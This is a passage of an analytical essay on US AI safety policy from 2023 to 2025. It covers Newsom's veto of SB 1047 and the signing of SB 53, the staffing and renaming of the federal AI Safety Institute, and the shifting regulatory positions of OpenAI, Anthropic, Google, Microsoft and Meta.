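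Newsom mostly agreed with Wiener on the need for regulation. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". Steve Scalise had made almost exactly that claim about AI rules three months earlier. Newsom also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it rested on evidence. Lofgren, by contrast, said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level, where Congress and the administration were "both moving".

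Newsom's veto message gives no sign that he was preparing for a Trump presidency. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and did not mention that a new president might change or close it. If he had expected Trump to win and dismantle federal safety work, his own reasoning about federal inaction would have given him a stronger case for signing. The campaign against SB 1047 also peaked in August and September, when Trump's price on the prediction market had fallen, which fits poorly with the idea that people were acting on his odds.

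Bailey (2024) wrote on 17 October that a more measured discussion was replacing the "once-dominant narrative of existential and catastrophic risks". His article, *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank. He cited discussions of AI at the United Nations General Assembly, where he noticed none of the previous year's apocalyptic rhetoric. Bailey is not neutral, since he opposed bills like SB 1047 and welcomed the change, but he wrote before the election, so its result could not have influenced his account. Newsom's message only partly fits Bailey's description, because the governor still wanted rules against catastrophe.

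If California was retreating from AI regulation, it was only on frontier safety. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that season, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, on subjects such as deepfakes, data transparency and labeling.

### Stated and suspected reasons

Newsom's demand for better evidence is well supported as a reason for the veto, because he acted on it. On the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state analyze AI's capabilities and risks, and a year later he signed a law that followed their report. His objection to regulating models by size is a weaker explanation, because that law also uses a compute threshold.

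Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were partly economic. Early in his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned twice in the message against holding back innovation. Earlier in September, at the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco, he had said he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". There is good evidence that he cared about the industry's health, but none of it shows how much this concern mattered compared with his other objections.

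The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is moderate. Newsom heard from powerful opponents of the bill, and he came close to admitting that such appeals could decide the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* quotes him calling SB 1047 one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The remark shows he was open to persuasion, but not who persuaded him. Supporters also lobbied him, and more than 125 actors, directors and other people in entertainment, including prominent Democrats, signed a letter asking him to sign the bill. A record of his calls in late September would be much better evidence than a long list of opponents.

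Some people have also suspected that Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, wanted to avoid a fight with technology donors. The evidence is weak, since it shows only that he had such ambitions and that the veto would have pleased some donors. Signing the bill might have pleased donors in Hollywood, and a national candidate might also have wanted credit for the country's first frontier safety law. A message in which an adviser weighed the veto's effect on a presidential campaign would change this assessment.

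Newsom's reasons for the veto can overlap. An objection first raised by a lobbyist may still be a good one, and a governor who worries about his state's economy will be more receptive to it. None of these reasons depends on Trump winning the election.

### The expert group and SB 53

After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pressed Pelosi and other opponents of SB 1047 on the claim that Congress should handle the issue. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group asked them to pass national rules, including the parts of the bill they had said they supported, such as whistleblower protections. California acted before Congress did.

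Newsom's experts included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders evaluate models. They thought compute thresholds worked best in combination with other measures. They also wrote that the evidence of models helping novices toward biological and other weapons had grown since the March draft.

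In early 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both taken from SB 1047. In July, after the experts had finished their work, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while continuing to encourage innovation.

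| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
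| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No |

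SB 53 is less ambitious than SB 1047. It makes developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and penalizes them for breaking those plans, but it does not let the state stop a release because the model is too dangerous. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from about $10 million to $1 million.

But SB 53, unlike SB 1047, is in force. California had no binding duties for frontier developers in September 2024 and several a year later, while the federal government was removing its own. The veto therefore delayed such duties in California by about a year and kept the stricter half of SB 1047 from becoming law.

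The election can explain little of the difference between the two bills. Newsom was governor throughout, and he published his objections to SB 1047 before the presidential election. Wiener would have had good reason to write a narrower bill in 2025 even if Harris had won. Trump's victory may have helped SB 53 in one respect, because Biden's reporting requirement was gone and Congress had not replaced it, which met Newsom's condition for California to act alone.

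## Executive-branch staffing and orders, before and after the vote

The executive branch offers the best evidence that a retreat had not begun before the election. The federal AI Safety Institute was still very new in 2024. It had no director until February, and it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the same summer that House Republicans ruled out a federal license and California Democrats lobbied against SB 1047. When Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September, he cited the institute as a body already working on national security risks.

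### Building the institute in 2024

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named the institute's first two leaders on 7 February 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped design Biden's executive order, became director. Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, became chief technology officer.

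Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the next five appointments to 16 April, the day Mitt Romney's group of senators proposed licenses for frontier models. The most important of the five for frontier safety was Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had started an early project to conduct third-party evaluations of frontier models.

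In March, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its critics say it dwells on future AI catastrophes and neglects present harms such as bias. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources and did not say how many people objected. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. One source complained that the department had rushed the hiring, but Kaushik replied on social media that the order's deadlines required speed.

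Raimondo appointed Christiano the following month, so the objections did not stop the institute from growing. But if VentureBeat's sources were right, some of the government's measurement experts distrusted the institute's work on catastrophic risk eight months before the vote, for reasons unrelated to Trump or industry lobbying.

Hiring was also rising elsewhere in the government. Lawfare describes Biden's "AI Talent Surge", a campaign to recruit data scientists, software engineers and computer scientists. The White House reported 250 hires by October 2024, and the campaign's task force planned to hire more than 500 people between September 2024 and September 2025. Because these figures cover the whole government, and most of the recruits probably never tested a frontier model, the figures are better evidence of the administration's plans than of the institute's size. Those plans were still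 expanding a few weeks before the election.

### Thin funding and early criticism

The AI Safety Institute had little money. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish it. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than $100 million of computing power, so the institute's funding was less than a tenth of the computing cost of one such model.

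NIST was also short of money. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that Congress had cut the agency's budget for that fiscal year. She said NIST had responded by freezing hiring, taking on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaling back some programs, according to the American Institute of Physics' *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). Biden requested much more money for AI standards in 2025. The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that new responsibilities would distract a small agency from its core programs.

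Low funding limited what the institute could do, but it is poor evidence of a retreat because the institute had never had more. Congress set the budget, so the shortage is also weak evidence that the Biden administration was losing interest.

Even earlier, in mid-December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants connected to the new institute. VentureBeat, citing Politico, reported that they complained about a lack of transparency and said NIST had not announced a competition for the money. The complaint centered on a possible grant to RAND, a large think tank with ties to the AI industry and to effective altruism.

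The letter came about six weeks after Biden signed his order, near the peak of federal interest in AI safety. It shows that the institute had to defend itself in Congress from the beginning. But its complaints were about procedure, and a member who strongly supported testing frontier models could have signed it.

### The departures and dismissals of early 2025

The institute's future became uncertain after Trump won. The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration*, published between the vote and the inauguration, warned that repealing Biden's order could eliminate the institute. Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM had recently urged congressional leaders to make it permanent.

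In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, the investor who had posted a list of Trump's supporters that July, to lead his work on AI and cryptocurrency. The choice was a sign of where policy might go, but it removed no one from NIST. Locascio left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. In her farewell statement, Kelly praised her colleagues and looked forward to their future work. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, noted on 20 February that neither NIST nor the AI Safety Institute had a permanent leader.

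Much larger losses seemed imminent. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and said the institute "is gutted" by the cuts. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported plans to dismiss up to roughly 500 employees. Some had already received verbal notice, but some of Bloomberg's sources said officials had not yet decided how many to dismiss. Lawfare later gave the number as 497, which would have been roughly one in seven of NIST's 3,400 or so employees.

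On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the planned number. Axios (2025) reports that 42 of them worked in the offices that carry out the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and that none of the 73 were technical staff. If so, the institute lost at most 31 people in this round and none of its technical testers. But Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) describes the 42 as people hired under powers in the CHIPS Act. NIST could use those powers to recruit experts in several fields, so some of the 42 may have worked outside the semiconductor offices, and the institute may have lost more than 31 people. Neither outlet says how many of the 73 came from the institute.

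The plan is also weaker evidence about AI policy than the headlines suggested. The administration was targeting probationary employees across the government because they were new. Meyer reports that probation typically lasts a year and that most of the institute's staff had not finished theirs, so the plan threatened the institute mainly because it was new. Elon Musk, who led the efficiency drive behind the cuts, had supported SB 1047. An official who wanted to abolish frontier testing might have welcomed the result, but the same cuts would have removed much of the staff of any recently created office.

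On 27 February, Axios (2025) reported that Congress had put even basic, bipartisan AI goals on hold while the administration prepared cuts at technology and science agencies and members waited for signals from the White House.

| Date | People | Number | Plan or fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Raimondo names Kelly and Tabassi | 2 | Fact |
| March 2024 | NIST staff reportedly threaten to resign over Christiano | Unknown | Threat |
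| 16 April 2024 | Raimondo names Christiano and four others | 5 | Fact |
| By May 2024 | NIST freezes hiring | Unknown | Fact |
| By October 2024 | White House reports AI hires across the government | 250 | Fact |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Task force intends to hire AI experts across the government | More than 500 | Plan |
| **5 November 2024** | **THE VOTE** | | |
| December 2024 | Trump selects Sacks | 1 | Fact |
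| Start of 2025 | Locascio leaves NIST | 1 | Fact |
| Early February 2025 | Kelly announces her departure | 1 | Fact |
| 19 February 2025 | Press reports planned dismissals at NIST | Up to about 500 | Plan |
| 3 March 2025 | Commerce Department dismisses NIST staff | 73 | Fact |

The decline shown in the list begins after the election. The closest thing to a decline before the vote was the hiring freeze, which affected all of NIST and did not stop the institute from recruiting. The first leaders left around the inauguration, and the first mass dismissals came six weeks after it.

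### Agreements, rules and reports before the vote

The administration's actions in the second half of 2024 were more mixed than its hiring. In July the Commerce Department published a report opposing restrictions on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and further train them. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a user may be able to remove the safeguards, so restricting such releases would have been one of the stronger measures available against misuse.

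The July report suggests the administration's ambition was limited, but it removed no protection because the government had not restricted open-weight models. Eight House Democrats took a similar position a month later when they opposed SB 1047, partly to protect open-source developers. Support for open models was common among Democrats that summer, and Trump's election prospects do not explain it well.

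On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on safety research, testing and evaluation. The same day, the California Senate gave final approval to SB 1047, which would have required safety measures. OpenAI opposed that bill while agreeing to voluntary federal testing. The agreements increased the government's capacity to test models. Biden's executive order required companies to report the results of their own tests, but the institute needed their cooperation to examine the models itself.

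Companies can decline voluntary testing, which is its weakness. Meyer notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help the institute with its guidelines and standards, while Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. The AI Now Institute objects more broadly that such arrangements let companies help set the standards for judging their own products. That criticism is fair if the agreements are treated as a substitute for binding duties, but the government institute could not have learned much about unreleased models without the companies that had built them.

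In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule on reporting by frontier developers. This was late, since Biden's order had required the department to impose reporting requirements by the end of January. A proposed rule has no legal force until the agency considers public comments and issues a final version, and the election was only about two months away. So officials were still trying to build up binding duties that autumn, but they had left much of the work until the end of Biden's term.

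On 24 October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Its title lists three aims: advancing American leadership in AI, using AI for national security, and fostering its "safety, security, and trustworthiness". According to the AI Now Institute, the memorandum recast the National AI Research Resource, a public program that began as a counterweight to the concentration of power in the AI industry, as a project for national competitiveness. In a speech on AI and national security the same day, Jake Sullivan called for heavy investment in the AI sector to strengthen the country's position against China.

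The memorandum and speech shifted the emphasis toward competition but withdrew no safety measures. On Election Day, the reporting requirement was still in force, and the institute had agreements with two leading developers.

### Revocation, and what outlasted it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as he had promised during the campaign. This ended the president's instruction that frontier developers must report to the government. Three days later he signed a replacement order, which started a review of what agencies had already done under that instruction. The new order aimed to undo existing federal AI policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", as quoted by the AI Now Institute.

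The proposed reporting rule was especially vulnerable because a proposal can lapse if an agency stops working on it, while removing a final rule usually requires a formal process. If Biden's Commerce Department had completed the rule by the summer of 2024, the new administration would have had more trouble removing it. The department's delay made the later retreat easier, even though the department was not retreating when it proposed the rule.

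The institute survived the revocation, though the Washington Examiner had thought it might not. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, announced on 10 February that it would work with the institute to evaluate models. Kelly had announced her departure days earlier. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists the institute among the initiatives that Trump kept, along with controls on chip exports to China and American participation in setting international standards.

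By the spring, members of Congress were using competition with China as an argument for a stronger institute. On 23 May, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role. They argued in *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) that the country needs to understand and predict China's progress in AI. A year earlier, Steve Scalise had cited the same rivalry as a reason not to regulate.

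In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety," but the center kept much of the institute's work. Government Executive (2026) reported in January that the administration wanted NIST to develop national standards for AI systems and planned to use the center for security analyses of frontier models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that NIST and the center had "a very important role" to play. Christiano's original assignment had likewise been to test frontier models for capabilities that raised national security concerns.

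The center still depended on NIST, a stretched agency. Trump's 2026 budget proposal would have cut NIST's funding by 28%, although Congress was on course to keep it roughly level, according to the American Institute of Physics. Haley Stevens, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the government was "losing talent and institutional knowledge". She was referring to wider cuts at NIST, including to manufacturing programs, so her complaint is little evidence of how many people were testing AI models.

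| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Commerce Department reports against restricting open-weight models | Declines a new restriction |
| 29 August 2024 | Institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Adds testing capacity |
| September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes a reporting rule | Would strengthen a binding duty |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden issues the security memorandum; Sullivan speaks | Stresses competition, keeps safety among the aims |
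| **5 November 2024** | **THE VOTE** | |
| **20 January 2025** | **Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order** | Ends the order's reporting duty |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs the replacement order | Puts earlier AI policies under review |
| 10 February 2025 | Scale AI announces work with the institute | Continues testing |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department renames the institute | Drops "safety", keeps frontier testing |

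Binding duties ended at the inauguration, but model testing outlasted the order that created it. This partly supports Leicht's view that public institutions provoke less resistance than binding rules. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) offers another explanation. It argues that Trump's officials attacked Biden's AI policies over diversity measures and supposed ideological bias, and were less interested in removing technical safety standards. In March 2025 it even predicted that Trump would restore parts of the order. This could explain why model testing survived, but not why the administration also gave up the reports from developers, which had little to do with diversity.

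### Was capacity still growing on polling day?

The institute probably did most of its hiring in the year that included the Senate roadmap, the House Republicans' meeting and the SB 1047 veto. The best evidence is its staff's probationary status, which later put their jobs at risk. Probation typically lasts a year, so if most of the staff were still on probation on 20 February 2025, most had joined after about February 2024.

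The inference does not show which months the new staff arrived in. Most could have joined by August, with hiring flat by 5 November, or some could have joined between the vote and the inauguration. Monthly headcounts would settle this. Without them, the best signs that growth continued into the autumn are the August agreements and the plan to hire hundreds more AI experts by September 2025. Nothing in the institute's own record that year points to a cut.

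Officials who expected Trump to win may also have hurried to finish agreements and rules while Biden was still in office, which would have made the growth look healthier than it was. Three of the administration's main AI actions came in the ten weeks before the vote. But the agreements and the proposed rule came in August and September, when Trump's price on the prediction market had fallen and officials should have felt less pressure to hurry. The 2023 order had also set deadlines running into the summer of 2024, so a cluster of results in the second half of that year is unsurprising. Either way, the government's capacity was higher at the end of the period than at the start.

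### Whether the language changed first

Officials spoke of American leadership in AI from the institute's start. In the Commerce Department's February 2024 announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*, Raimondo says she wants the country "to lead the world in the development of safe, responsible AI" and calls innovation America's greatest strength. Counting mentions of leadership or innovation would therefore show no sharp change at the election.

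Officials did change what they meant by leadership. In February 2024, Raimondo used it to mean being first to make AI safe. By October, Sullivan was talking about staying ahead of China, with the government helping the companies. Under Trump, some officials began to treat safety as an obstacle. In Paris in February 2025, JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues consider this change in framing, including the avoidance of the word "safety", the most notable early difference between the two administrations.

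The official language changed before the staffing did, in two steps. The first came just before the vote, while the government was still adding AI staff, and it kept safety among the official aims. The second, larger step came between the inauguration and the March dismissals. Sullivan may have stressed China because he thought the argument would remain persuasive if Trump won, which was then more likely than not according to the prediction market. There is no direct evidence that this was his reason, and Biden had already tightened chip controls against China several times, so the subject was not new to his administration.

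Not everyone in the new administration talked like Vance. At his confirmation hearing in late January 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and praised its scientists' understanding of AI. He wanted a "light-touch" approach in which the government set standards for the world to follow. The Senate confirmed him on 18 February, the day before the press reported that his department was preparing to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's staff.

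## What the AI companies asked for, 2023 to 2025

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models, but they disagreed about California's SB 1047. On 21 August, eight days before the institute announced the agreements, each company sent a letter about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic thought it was probably worth having. Their disagreement is evidence against the view that the whole industry turned against safety rules in 2024.

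AI companies talk about risk, take positions on binding law, and do safety work on their own models. A company can do more of one while doing less of another. Only positions on binding law measure a company's support for regulation, but people often cite the other two as evidence of that support.

### What Altman offered in May 2023

Claims that OpenAI reversed itself usually start with Sam Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because officials normally cannot refuse it. In his spoken opening he dropped registration, but said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing.

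Altman was firmest when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, with independent auditors checking the results.

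Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that licensing was meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could already do. On liability, he told Richard Durbin that he did not yet know the right answer, and that users and the businesses building on OpenAI's tools bore some responsibility too. When Lindsey Graham pressed him, he agreed that companies should have clear responsibility for harm.

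Altman's offer would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling at the time, so the company gave up little by making it. The offer may still have been sincere, but the testimony is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a law that could soon bind it.

### Altman's proposals beside SB 1047

Fifteen months later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener about SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country against China. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

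Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although Kwon objected to giving the state attorney general and a new state board responsibility for catastrophic risks. Kwon did not object to the bill's tests, audits, shutdown rule or penalties. Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener called the warning about departures a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based.

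The table compares Altman's testimony with the bill that the legislature passed a week after OpenAI's letter.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | SB 1047 | Stricter on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | License from a new agency, which could revoke it; registration as an alternative in his written statement | No license; a statement of compliance to the attorney general | Altman, if licensing |
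| Models covered | Above a threshold of capabilities | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Depends on the capability threshold |
| Safety before release | Specific tests that a model must pass | Developer's own assessment and reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Altman, if the agency sets hard tests |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Similar |
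| Publication | Results of evaluations | Redacted safety protocol | Similar |
| Liability | "Clear responsibility" for companies, with no sums | Penalties of up to 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat | SB 1047 |
| Shutdown ability | Absent from his written statement | Required | SB 1047 |
| Whistleblowers | Absent from his written statement | Protected | SB 1047 |
| Enforcement | New federal agency | State attorney general | Depends on the enforcer |

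Altman had proposed more than Wiener did on the central question of whether a company needs approval before releasing a dangerous model. The bill's statement of compliance, described in Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, is much closer to registration than to a license. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the bill's penalties and shutdown rule went beyond anything Altman had endorsed, but Kwon did not make that argument.

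The legislature estimated that no existing model reached SB 1047's threshold, so the bill, like the license Altman proposed, was meant for later systems. OpenAI therefore could not easily object that it came too soon. Altman might have set a higher capability threshold, but he never said where it should be.

The testimony and the bill clearly conflict only on state enforcement, which Kwon emphasized. Kwon's preference for national rules was not new. Altman had testified about a federal agency and told senators that the United States should act first, but that effective rules would need global reach. Gary Marcus, another witness at the hearing, warned that differing rules in states such as Missouri and California could force companies to train expensive models repeatedly.

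The federal bills that OpenAI chose to support weaken the federal argument. Kwon wrote that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that OpenAI had endorsed. One would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third was about AI education. None would have required a frontier developer to do anything before releasing a model. Kwon did not mention the federal licensing framework that Mitt Romney's group had published four months earlier, although it was much closer to Altman's testimony than any of the three bills. However, Romney's framework was not yet a bill, so OpenAI had no federal licensing bill to endorse.

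Kwon also wrote that Biden's executive order "included a series of voluntary commitments". The companies had made those commitments three months before the order, and the order's main rule for frontier developers was compulsory. Someone reading only the letter would hardly learn that these developers already had a binding federal duty.

### Was this the first concrete bill?

The most charitable account of OpenAI's behavior is that it supported regulation in principle throughout and opposed a specific bill because of the bill's flaws. Companies often do this, and in that case the difference between the testimony and the letter would not show a retreat.

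OpenAI had dealt with concrete legislation in Europe before SB 1047, the first serious American bill of its kind. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Altman said in London, about a week after his Senate testimony, that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the act. He withdrew the threat within days.

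This history supports the charitable account in one way, since OpenAI was already supporting regulation in general while resisting particular texts at the height of the safety debate. If so, its opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with its earlier conduct, and company support at its peak was weaker than it looked. But the history also makes the testimony a less reliable guide to what OpenAI would accept. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, drew the harsher conclusion in August 2024, complaining that the company called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill.

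The AI Now Institute takes the same view of the industry, but it makes the reversal look larger by describing SB 1047 as a "minor safety provision" that imposed baseline documentation and review. The bill was not minor, because it would have forbidden the release of some models and allowed fines of millions of dollars against their developers. A company could have supported most AI regulation and still disliked this bill.

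The letter is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI did not oppose the bill to please Trump. Kwon called Biden's order a "landmark" and wrote that OpenAI supported it, six weeks after the Republican platform committee had approved a promise to repeal it. He had reason to be polite about the order, since he was writing to a Democrat and copying in a Democratic governor, but a company preparing for Trump's return had no need to praise it so warmly.

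### Anthropic's different path

Anthropic faced the same bill and the same election, and it competed with OpenAI for customers and investors. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It wanted to drop the proposed state regulator and have the state focus on companies whose carelessness led to disaster, instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred. These were substantial changes, but the AI Now Institute goes too far in describing the letter as coming out against the bill.

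Wiener made several of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He did not ask Newsom to sign it. But the only other leading AI developer whose main business was frontier models to go as far that summer was xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, personally endorsed the bill.

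On 31 October, five days before the vote, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months and proposed a law requiring companies to publish safety policies and follow them. Anthropic preferred a federal law but accepted that states might have to act if Congress was too slow. Bettors then gave Trump about a two in three chance of winning, so the timing suggests that Anthropic was not adjusting its positions to the expected result.

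Anthropic kept asking for AI safety policy after the 2024 election. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it recommended that the government keep the capacity to test models for national security risks. In a June article in *The New York Times*, Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as too blunt and called for a national transparency standard. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September.

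Anthropic's requests, however, became milder before the election, as did proposals in the Senate and California. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that the country needed a system of testing and auditing for new and more powerful models. By October 2024 his company was mainly asking for published safety plans, with incentives to make them good. It had also helped to remove the proposed regulator from SB 1047, though it still wanted a binding law.

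The difference between the two companies counts against any explanation that would have pushed all developers the same way, including competition with China and the election. Lobbying explains the difference better, since a rule would burden some companies more than others. Anthropic already had a written policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, so it had less to fear from a law requiring one. Its founders had also left OpenAI partly over safety, so its position may reflect conviction as well as self-interest.

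### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's position in 2023 was the closest to Altman's. In May of that year its president, Brad Smith, proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them, and in September he told the Hawley-Blumenthal subcommittee that he supported licensing. Microsoft's position on SB 1047 is harder to establish than its rivals'. It had more to retreat from than any company except OpenAI, but its public record in 2024 does not clearly show when it retreated.

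Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate, but the company opposed a single new regulator. It told the Commerce Department that June that existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, with guidance from NIST. Google's objections to SB 1047, raised in a 2024 letter to Wiener, were consistent with this position because the bill would have created a state AI agency.

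IBM was equally consistent. At the May 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery told senators that IBM had been calling for "precision regulation" for years, by which she meant rules for risky uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

There is little sign that Meta ever supported the kind of AI safety regulation at issue, though it is sometimes included among the companies that abandoned it. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, three days before it joined the White House commitments. A license requirement would have threatened such releases, since a regulator might well refuse to allow a release that the developer could not undo. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed fears that AI would threaten humanity and opposed regulating research. Meta also wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047. It did promise to test its models and share information about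 risks, but those promises were voluntary.

OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing in 2023, but Google, IBM and Meta did not. Any fall in company support before the election would therefore have to come mostly from OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Talk about risk kept rising

OpenAI's website shows that the company was still talking about danger in August 2024, although Kwon's letter might suggest otherwise. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on the site between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", and counted each group by year.

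| Word group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |

Mentions of safety rose by 79% between 2023 and 2024, and mentions of risk by 90%. The 2025 figures cover only six or seven months, which makes the drop from 2024 look like a collapse. At the same pace over a full year, OpenAI would have mentioned safety roughly 550 to 640 times and risk roughly 340 to 400 times. That would be a modest fall from 2024 for safety and possibly no fall for risk.

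OpenAI's mentions of governance followed a different pattern. They fell by almost half in 2024 and would have reached only nine or ten in 2025 at the same pace. This is consistent with OpenAI still talking about dangerous models but talking less about who should control them. The numbers are small, though, and a few long articles about governance in 2023 could account for the difference.

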